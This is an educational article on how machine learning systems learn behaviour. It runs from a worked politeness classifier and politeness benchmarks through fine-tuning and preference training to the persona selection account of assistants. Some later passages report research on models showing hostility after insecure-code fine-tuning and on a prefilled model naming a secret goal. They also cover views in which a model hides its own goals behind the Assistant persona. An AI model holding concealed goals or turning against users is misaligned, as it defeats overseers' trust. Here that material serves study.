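# How machine learning systems acquire behaviour from data, and why it is hard to train a pleasant and sensible assistant

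## How does a machine learn behaviour from labelled examples?

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs whose behaviour comes from data. A person supplies examples and a procedure for adjusting numbers, rather than writing the rules as in ordinary programming. Any resulting rules are spread across those numbers, usually in a form that nobody can read. Spam filters, speech recognition and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude all work this way. The chat assistants run on language models, which are programs that continue a text one piece at a time.

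People expect an assistant to be polite without grovelling, not to go along with requests that make no sense, and to give bad news when the news is bad. Developers have no formula for such conduct, only data and ways of training on it, and it is hard to get from examples of good conduct to good conduct in a new situation. The same difficulty appears in a much smaller program that scores how polite a request is.

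### Examples, labels and features

Suppose a company wants such a program for its internal email. Staff collect a few thousand requests that colleagues have sent one another and ask people to label each one polite or impolite. Each request and its label form an example. Supervised learning means adjusting a model so that its outputs match the labels in a set of examples, called the training data.

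*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that anyone limited to one question about a learning algorithm ask what its objective function is, meaning the quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise. In supervised learning, this is always some measure of the gap between the predictions and the labels. The method is much the same whether the program has to name a handwritten digit, estimate a town's median income or identify a rude email.

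A computer works on numbers, so somebody first has to turn each request into numbers. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of an example. The company's program starts with a single feature, x, which is 1 if the request contains the word "please" and 0 if it does not. One feature gives the program very little information, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

The program also has two parameters, the numbers that training changes. One is a weight, w, which sets how much "please" counts. The other is a bias, b, a weight that counts towards every request whatever its words. The program adds them into a score and then squeezes the score into a probability:

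z = b + w·x

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive scores push p towards 1, which stands for "polite", and large negative ones push it towards 0. Statisticians call this model logistic regression.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. If p is the probability the model gives to "polite", logistic regression uses a loss of −ln(p) when the label is "polite" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "impolite". The loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. For a request labelled "polite", it is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.9 when p is 0.4, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

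### One training step

Training begins with both weights at zero, so the program gives every request a probability of 0.5. The first example, "Could you please say more about this source?", is labelled "polite", so the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.693.

The next step is to find which way to move each weight. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases, and the list of all the slopes is the gradient. The label y is 1 for polite and 0 for impolite. In logistic regression, the slope for the bias is p − y, and the slope for the "please" weight is (p − y)·x. Here both are 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Because they are negative, a small increase in either the bias or the "please" weight would lower the loss.

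Gradient descent moves every weight a little against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 1, each weight goes from 0 to 0.5. The score for the request is now 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the probability rises to 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313. This completes one training step. Training the largest language models takes a very large number of steps based on the same idea, with billions of weights instead of two.

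The bias moved as well, so the program now gives a probability of 0.622 even to a request with no "please" in it. A single polite example has raised the probability for every request, and other examples correct this. "So can you retrieve it or not?" is labelled "impolite" and has no "please", so only the bias has a slope, 0.622, and the same step takes the bias down to −0.122. Requests without "please" now get 0.469 and requests with it get 0.593. If training goes round the whole collection often enough, in small steps, the probability the program gives to requests with "please" settles at the share of those requests that people marked polite, and likewise for requests without it.

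After the first step, when both weights are 0.5, the program gives the new request "Could you please stop wasting my time?" the same probability as the courteous question about a source. The request contains "please", so x is 1, the score is 1, and the probability is 0.731.

The calculation was correct. The step used only the size of the error and the presence of a word in the request. Politeness concerns how one person treats another, and the program has learned a cue that often goes along with it.

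Adding the rude request to the training data with the label "impolite" does not fix the error, because the courteous request has the same features. Starting from weights of 0.5 and 0.5, one training step on the rude request moves both weights to −0.231 and lowers its probability of being polite to 0.386, but the courteous request's probability drops to 0.386 too. However long training runs, this program must give the two sentences the same probability. More examples cannot help when the features leave out the difference between the sentences. The program needs another feature, such as one for the word "wasting". Training can then give "please" a positive weight and "wasting" a negative one large enough to outweigh it.

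Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs outside its training data, such as new words and phrasings, and the purpose of training is to make it behave well on them. A program that stored every training request in a table, next to its label, would have a loss of zero on the training data and be useless on the next email. To estimate generalisation, developers hold back some labelled examples, called the test set, and use them only to score the model after training. The test set is a good check on memorising but a weaker one on reliance on misleading cues, because developers usually draw it from the same source as the training data. If hardly anyone in that source uses "please" with contempt, the program can do well on the test and still fail on an email from a colleague who does.

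### The Stanford Politeness Corpus

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues built a real version of this program for *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013). They assembled a set of requests, later called the Stanford Politeness Corpus, from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors write to one another and the comments on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request was two sentences long, and the second ended in a question mark. The team had people rate 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, out of about 409,000 in total.

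The team recruited the raters, paid workers living in the United States, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and vetted them with a language questionnaire and a paraphrasing task. It asked each rater to imagine that a co-worker had emailed the request, and to move a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Five people rated every request. Some raters use the ends of a slider while others stay near the middle, so the team rescaled each person's scores to a common range before averaging the five.

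That average is the label. It comes only from the reactions of five people, and those reactions differ. The team sorted the requests by score, divided them into quarters and counted how often all five raters placed a request on the same side of neutral. For Wikipedia, they did so on 62% of requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite, but on only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. For Stack Exchange, the figures were 37% and 46% at the ends and 4% and 6% in the middle. Randomly shuffled ratings would have produced unanimity on fewer than 20% of requests in any quarter, so the low figures in the middle show that the raters were split over which side of neutral those requests fell on.

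Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore left the middle half of the requests out of the prediction task. They labelled the top quarter "polite" and the bottom quarter "impolite", which gave them 1,089 requests of each kind from Wikipedia and 1,651 of each from Stack Exchange. The choice is defensible because a label that raters disagree on is a poor test of a program, but it means that the well-known accuracy figures cover only the easier half of the requests.

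The team trained two classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. The first had a feature for every reasonably common word. The second added about twenty features drawn from linguistic work on politeness, such as thanks, apologies, hedges and indirect questions. Both used a method that, like logistic regression, learns a weight for each feature and adds them up. To measure human performance, the team collected three new ratings of each request and checked how often their average fell on the same side as the original label. Random guessing would score 50%.

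| Trained on | Tested on | Words only | Words and linguistic features | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 74.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 64.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |
| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 75.4% | 86.7% |

When tested on the community it was trained on, the better classifier came within three percentage points of human accuracy. It did considerably worse on a different community. The version trained on Wikipedia scored 67.5% on Stack Exchange, compared with 78.2% for the version trained on Stack Exchange requests. Requests on both sites were in the same language and the raters followed the same instructions, so some of what the classifier had learned was specific to Wikipedia.

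In the corpus's Wikipedia requests, the politeness of "please" depended on its position. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence, as in "Could you please say more", scored 0.49 on a scale where the average request scores zero, and 57% of them fell in the politest quarter. Those that opened a sentence with "Please", as in "Please do not remove warnings", scored −0.30. The team's explanation is that the opening "Please" tends to introduce a command, which can make the word sound insincere. A classifier with one feature per word gives "please" the same weight in both positions. The linguistic features included a separate one for each position, which is part of what a person's knowledge of language added to the word counts.

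### How language models do on the same question

A present-day language model needs no hand-made list of features, and a user can ask it directly whether a request is polite. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. Early results were unimpressive. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) tested the approach on 498 requests from the Stanford corpus, adding back the in-between requests as a third class, "neutral". OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 59.7 on a measure that averages performance over the three classes, where guessing gives 33.3. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, scored 75.8 after supervised training on labelled requests. GPT-4 was by far the more capable system, but RoBERTa had been trained on these particular raters' judgements.

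People disagree about where those lines fall. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people rated the politeness of office emails from one to five, with nearly seven raters per email. Their agreement was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If a model's rating of such an email differs from the label, it may still match what a minority of raters chose.

Some of what a model learns about politeness from English requests carries over to other languages. For *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected requests from Wikipedia talk pages in nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Tamil and Hungarian, and had native speakers rate their politeness. They trained a multilingual model only on 1,926 English requests from the 2013 corpus. It classified 89.2% of English test requests correctly and averaged 80.8% across the nine other languages, ranging from 86.8%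 in Hindi to 66.8% in Russian. Individual raters, measured against their fellow raters, reached around 90%. This test also used only the requests rated in the top and bottom quarters for politeness.

Harder tests measure whether a model can choose the right form of politeness for a given relationship. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders and strangers, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends and children. In *BanglaSocialBench*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) described everyday situations to twelve models in Bangla and asked how one person should address the other. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable form 81.2% of the time. When models made mistakes, they tended to be too formal, especially when an elder was speaking to someone younger, which suggests that they relied more on a safe default than on the relationship. In Korean, where verb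 endings mark the level of respect, models had trouble even telling neighbouring levels apart. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of car assistants, models acting as judges agreed with people at a rate of 0.69, and adding a simple hand-written check of the endings raised that to 0.94.

A model's reply can sound polite and still break the local rules of courtesy. Under *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual courtesy, a taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on role-played scenes of this kind. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations in the scenes that called for *taarof*. A reply that warmly thanks the driver and accepts the free ride, for example,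 would pass the classifier but break the custom. Native speakers scored 81.8% in those scenes, and people with no Iranian background scored 42.3%, about the same as Llama 3. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% when the scenes were in Persian instead of English. It had evidently learned a good part of the custom in training, but often failed to apply it when the scene was in English.

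The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but do not apply its norms reliably across cultures. The Bangla and Persian results fit this conclusion. However, both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models have improved a great deal on at least one difficult kind of politeness.

That kind is mock politeness, courteous wording with hostile intent, as in "Could you please stop wasting my time?" *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) tested how well six models could sort 100 short Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock-polite. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 81% right and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86%. The models had little trouble with open rudeness, but a closer look at one of them, Kimi K2, showed that it often mistook mock politeness for sincere politeness. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*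 (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger and harder test based on a Chinese television drama about rival consorts at the imperial court, using 47 hours of commentary by an expert on the show to establish what each line really meant. On the same three-way sorting, GPT-5 scored 59.4%, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash each scored 89.6%. The newest systems can therefore mostly tell mock politeness from sincere politeness, at least in this drama, which may well have been in their training data. They do worse at describing how each person in the room would take the remark, with a best score of 58.4%.

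When a label depends on information missing from the input, even a very capable model can't reliably predict it. The two-sentence problem in the worked example showed this on a small scale. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a language model had to identify the strategy behind various pieces of feedback. It identified all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 veiled criticisms. The people who supplied the labels had known what the speaker privately thought. For example, "It was interesting" counts as veiled criticism once one knows that the speaker gave the performance zero out of three, but the model had only the words.

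### Shortcuts

The word "please" in the small program is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label is about. In the usual classroom example, every wolf in a set of training photographs stands in snow and every husky stands on grass. A classifier can label them all correctly by detecting snow. It will also score perfectly on held-back photographs from the same set, but it will label a husky in snow as a wolf. Gradient descent can produce a classifier that detects either the snow or the animal, since both reduce the loss. If anything, snow is more likely, because a large white area is easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle.

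"Please" is a less clear case of a shortcut than snow. Snow has nothing to do with being a wolf, but polite people do say "please", so a classifier that ignored the word would lose useful evidence. It becomes a shortcut when the classifier treats the word as proof of politeness. Experts who reviewed a model's reasoning about politeness for *T-FIX* (2025) found it reliable on "please" and "thank you" but too generous towards phrases such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which soften only some of the sentences they appear in. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) gives cruder examples. In one, someone complains of finding only vague opinions, then gushes about a "treasure trove of knowledge", and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, rated it polite.

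Changing a suspected cue, while leaving everything else as it was, shows more about what a model relies on than a single wrong answer does. Kang and colleagues consistently renamed the characters in their court drama and kept the dialogue and the relationships between the roles. A model that works out the meaning of a line from who says what to whom should give the same answers after the change. The accuracy of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 67.9% to 58.2%, so around ten points of its score had depended on the names. The drama is famous, and a model trained on enough discussion of it can associate a particular consort with scheming and get the answer without much help from the scene. The accuracy of a small model that the team had trained on expert readings of lines from the same drama barely changed, going from 63.4% to 64.1%.

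Tests, like training sets, can contain shortcuts. In a multiple-choice question, the right answer may be longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. While building their test, Kang and colleagues had a small model attempt each question from the answer options alone, with the scene removed, and rewrote any question it could get right that way. Without such a check, a high score might have shown only that the models could pick out the right answer by cues such as its length or wording.

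### Next-word prediction

Paying five raters to label each of 11,000 requests is expensive, and 11,000 requests is a tiny amount of text. Developers of language models avoid this expense by taking the labels from the text itself.

Hiding the last word of the sentence "Could you please say more" leaves "Could you please say" as the input and "more" as the label. Hiding "say" as well leaves "Could you please" as the input and "say" as the label. A five-word sentence yields four such examples, without anyone having to label them. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* notes that any word can serve as data or as a label, which is why researchers call the arrangement self-supervised. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the principle is the same.

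A language model uses the same arithmetic, but it produces a score for every word in its vocabulary, whereas the politeness program produced only one, for "polite". To convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

For example, if a vocabulary has four words, "more", "less", "nothing" and "goodbye", and all the scores are zero before training, each word has a probability of 0.25 and the loss on the label "more" is 1.386. The slope for each word's score is again the probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for the others, so it is −0.75 for "more" and 0.25 for each of the rest. One step with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the scores, raises the score for "more"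 to 0.75 and lowers the other three to −0.25. The probability of "more" rises from 0.25 to 0.475, and the loss falls to 0.744. With a vocabulary of two words, the calculation reduces to logistic regression.

In the politeness program, a person decided that "please" should be a feature. A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations in which each layer works on the results of the one before, and these intermediate results serve as features. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so it shapes both the features and how the network uses them. The network can therefore learn to treat "please" differently at the start of a sentence and in the middle without anyone pointing out the distinction. Shortcuts in such a network are also hard to find, because there is no list of features to look through.

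Predicting the next word is nearly mechanical for most words, but some are much harder to predict. The same explainer gives the example of the last page of an Agatha Christie mystery, cut off just before the detective names the murderer. Predicting the name without having seen the book takes grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some idea of what the characters know and want. Text is full of smaller puzzles like this, and a model trained to lower its loss on all of them at once acquires a great deal of usable knowledge, including much about how people are polite to each other.

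When a model learns to predict the next word in a text, the label is only the word somebody happened to write, whereas a rater who marks a request "polite" is judging it. In a letter that says "Could you please stop wasting my time", the correct label after "stop" is "wasting", and a model that gave a high probability to something kinder instead would have a larger loss. A model trained this way on a very large collection of text learns to continue a gracious letter graciously and an abusive one abusively, and the stages of training that turn it into an assistant have to start from there.

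## How does training turn a text predictor into an assistant?

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues any text the way a document in its training data might have continued, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may carry on with "What is the capital of Canada?", because questions on the web often come in lists. It may also produce four multiple-choice options, or a forum user's complaint that the question comes up too often. Each of these is a reasonable prediction, even from a model that would name Canberra in another context.

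In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe entering "Please write me a poem about cats" into Claude Opus 4.6 without the formatting that marks a text as a user's message. The model closed the quotation marks and produced a block of settings from a Jupyter notebook, a kind of file that programmers use, as though the request had been a line in that file. Opus 4.6 had completed its training as an assistant, but in the researchers' experience its output outside the chat format looks much like a base model's.

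A prompt alone can make a base model behave somewhat like an assistant. The developer lays the text out as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, puts the request in the user's turn and lets the model write the next one. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with fourteen sample conversations placed before the request. After so many helpful replies, the most probable continuation is another helpful reply. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the good behaviour lasts only while the samples are there. Developers therefore change the weights as well, in stages called post-training.

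### Supervised fine-tuning

The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on demonstrations. Each demonstration consists of a request, x, and a complete response that somebody considers good, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T. The loss for one demonstration is

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each response token, given the request and the response so far. The loss is the next-word loss from pretraining, summed over only the response tokens. The model still receives the request as input but isn't trained to predict it, because its job is to reply to users, not write their messages.

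Suppose the demonstrated answer to the question about Australia is "It is Canberra", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303, or 3.219, and most of it comes from the low probability given to "Canberra". A second model gives the words probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. It predicts the capital better but is less likely to start the sentence with "It", so its loss is also 3.219. The formula rewards a model for giving high probability to the demonstrator's exact words, in order. An equally good answer in other words counts as an error, and training reinforces a false statement in a demonstration as strongly as a true one.

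The best-known early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers. The loss on held-back demonstrations began to rise after a single pass through the data, at which point developers would normally stop training. The team made sixteen passes anyway, because people continued to prefer the results. The model's accuracy in predicting the demonstrations was evidently a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

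### Preference training

People can often recognise a good response that they could not have written. CeSIA's *Learning from feedback*, a chapter in an online textbook on AI safety, illustrates this with a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. A formula for a good backflip took two hours to write and produced a clumsy one. The robot learned a better backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

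Preference training applies the same idea to text. For each of about 33,000 prompts, InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so the rankings supplied at least about 200,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used these to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses a labeller would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any human ratings, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version.

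The labellers were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. Even with detailed instructions, they agreed with one another on which response was better only 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening and not used to produce training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers. Those accuracies could not rise much, because the labellers disagreed so often.

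The labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included good examples. They even preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the demonstrations.

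InstructGPT had not learned good sense to the same degree. It still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and went along with instructions based on false premises. The ratings may partly explain this. The labellers had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a short prompt. They put helpfulness first during training, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say the model was fitted to the stated preferences of one group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

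### How much does fine-tuning teach?

A year later, researchers at Meta and several universities tested how much of this training an assistant needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They chose varied requests but kept the responses uniform in tone. For example, they excluded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, and picked the Reddit material by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes.

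Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through preference training. LIMA also did better than Alpaca, a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use when answering users, a view they named the superficial alignment hypothesis.

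LIMA's safety results suggest that it learned the form of a refusal from very little data, but not the judgement needed to work out reliably what a user intends. Thirteen of its thousand training examples showed a harmful request being refused, wholly or in part, with an explanation. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the user had not stated that intent.

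The preference figures are also weaker evidence than they look. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained with the LIMA recipe to models trained on 1,000 examples of the task at hand, such as school mathematics. The LIMA-style model got many of the mathematics problems wrong, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its responses to those of the model with mathematics training. A win rate of this kind partly measures presentation, which is what fine-tuning supplies according to the hypothesis.

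Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found a way to separate style from the other changes made by chat training. They took the base version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained only its last layer, which turns the network's internal results into scores for the next token, to match the chat version's word choices. The resulting model can open a reply differently or set it out in steps, but all the processing before the last layer is still the base model's.

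| Model | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B restyled | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B restyled | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% |

On tests of toxic language and harmful requests, restyling alone did as well as the full chat training. On average, it recovered 58% of the chat training's improvement in mathematics and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The restyled model correctly worked out the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Restyling was enough to make the model write out the steps, which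 brought it much closer to the right answer, but changing the last layer was not enough to make it add correctly.

Part of the quarrel comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which left terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" without a precise definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. The complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. With access to a model's weights θ, the program can be shorter:

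C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ on task T

A set of fine-tuning examples, a small change to the weights and a clever prompt all count as programs, so we can compare their lengths in bits. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, but any program that reaches it gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could be enough for a model to perform strongly on some of the tasks they tried, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. They also found that base models could reach strong results, but that getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and that post-training shortened the programs needed by several orders of magnitude.

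These findings partly support both sides of the dispute. The ability was within reach of the base model, as Zhou and colleagues thought, but reaching it could take a great deal of information, most of which post-training had already supplied. Any cutoff between superficial and deep is a matter of choice, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set one. They also did not test tact or good judgement, so it is unknown whether a few kilobytes would be as effective for those.

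Experiments on teaching new abilities have also produced conflicting results. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews findings that fine-tuning mainly shifts stylistic words, and that forcing in new facts at this stage makes a model invent more. Marks and colleagues cite one result on each side. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. The safest interpretation is that a small amount of post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and that a large amount can add new ones.

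### The persona selection model

If post-training mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining, it has many characters to draw on. A base model has to predict the words of doctors, trolls, courtiers and fictional robots, and it does so better if it captures how each kind of character thinks and talks. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. According to their persona selection model, which they credit largely to earlier writers, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and a chatbot's user is in effect talking to that character.

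They describe post-training as a process of updating on evidence. The base model starts with a spread of possibilities for who the Assistant might be, and each training example shifts the weight towards characters who would have responded that way. In symbols,

p(persona | example) ∝ p(persona) × p(response | request, persona)

Suppose the character in the assistant's turn is a patient expert with probability 0.2, a curt forum regular with probability 0.5, or a joker with probability 0.3. The training example is a careful, courteous answer, which the expert would give with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Multiplying each character's two probabilities gives 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and dividing by their total gives updated probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. One example has tripled the expert's probability, which also makes the expert's other traits more likely,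 even those the example didn't show. This would explain why models fine-tuned to write insecure code have expressed hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues offer this account as an approximation, and they think it is probably too strong to claim that fine-tuning only changes the probabilities of characters.

Some of their evidence is behaviour that nobody would have trained for on purpose. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a standard goal for runaway AI in writing on the subject. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that, so pretraining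 text is the likely source. The essay *llms roleplay characters* points out that this text has changed. The first chatbots had no examples of the character they were supposed to play, while current models have been trained on a great deal of writing about how chatbots behave.

Studies of the networks' internal activity give more direct evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies directions in that activity that correspond to traits. Adding such a direction while the model writes strengthens the trait in the text, and directions taken from early in pretraining still had this effect on the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple detectors can identify emotional content from internal activity as accurately in base models as in their fine-tuned versions. Both results fit the selection account, which implies, according to *Base Models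 Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), that a base model already has all the "ingredients" of the Assistant. Neither result rules out that post-training adds other things. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of the internal features were new after post-training, and they note that new features often relate to refusals or false information. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to find.

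A model can learn what it needs for a behaviour during pretraining and still not show that behaviour reliably. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to build an assistant's values into the pretraining text from the start. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the difference between the two appeared only after fine-tuning.

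Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they compare several views:

- On the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character that it simulates.
- On the shoggoth view, which takes its name from a fictional alien creature, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching personas. It might keep changing them until one holds the user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim.
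- On the actor view, there is another human-like persona behind the Assistant, which may play the part faithfully or bend it to its own ends.
- On the author view, the model is writing a whole story, and the plot may call for a helpful assistant to turn bad later on.

The notebook continuation is evidence against the stronger forms of the shoggoth view, because a model with firm goals of its own should show some sign of them outside the chat format. Another experiment is evidence against the opposite view, that the finished model merely predicts text. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the task, with heads for a problem about dice and tails for working out how to poison a city's water. They let Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the next word of the user's message, and it wrote "heads" with 88% probability and "tails" with 1%. Its base model gave the two outcomes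 about even odds on average across many variants. So the Assistant's preferences had come to affect how the model wrote the user's words. The experiment does not settle the matter, because defenders of the operating system view can answer that traits leak from one persona to the others, and the shoggoth view can also explain the result.

Marks and colleagues illustrate what would refute the persona account with a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Either way, the line can still be explained as the character speaking. If the number were part of a coded message to the reader, however, the line would serve a purpose outside the character. Evidence that an assistant's words worked like this, or that it acted in ways no human, fictional or machine character would, would count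 against the account. By this reasoning, odd mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, do not count against it, because they may reflect a weak simulator. That is reasonable in each case, but it makes results that don't fit the account easy to explain away. Successful predictions made before an experiment would support the account more than explanations offered afterwards.

The persona account may also become less accurate over time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and that longer and more intensive training may make models less like personas. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that selecting a helpful character has worked so far, but considers it a risky basis for controlling systems far more capable than people.

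### Why imitation breaks down over many steps

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model its character by imitation. CeSIA classes the method as a form of behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies what an expert did in each recorded situation. A learner trained this way can score well on single steps and still be likely to make a mistake over a long sequence. If it makes the wrong move 1% of the time, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

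The damage depends on what happens after the first mistake. An expert makes few mistakes, so the demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from them. A learner that makes a mistake is then in a situation its training never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell worked out the consequences in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises the argument. If the learner has probability ε of making a mistake at each of H steps, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it fails at all H − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over t gives an expected number of failures that can grow in proportion to εH², up to a maximum of H.

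With ε at 1%, the expected number of failed steps is 0.53 in a task of 10 steps and 1.97 in a task of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the failures. At 100 steps, about 37 are expected to fail, compared with 1 if the learner could recover from each mistake immediately. Errors can grow even faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in some tasks where actions vary smoothly, as in steering, the learner's deviation can grow by a constant factor at every step.

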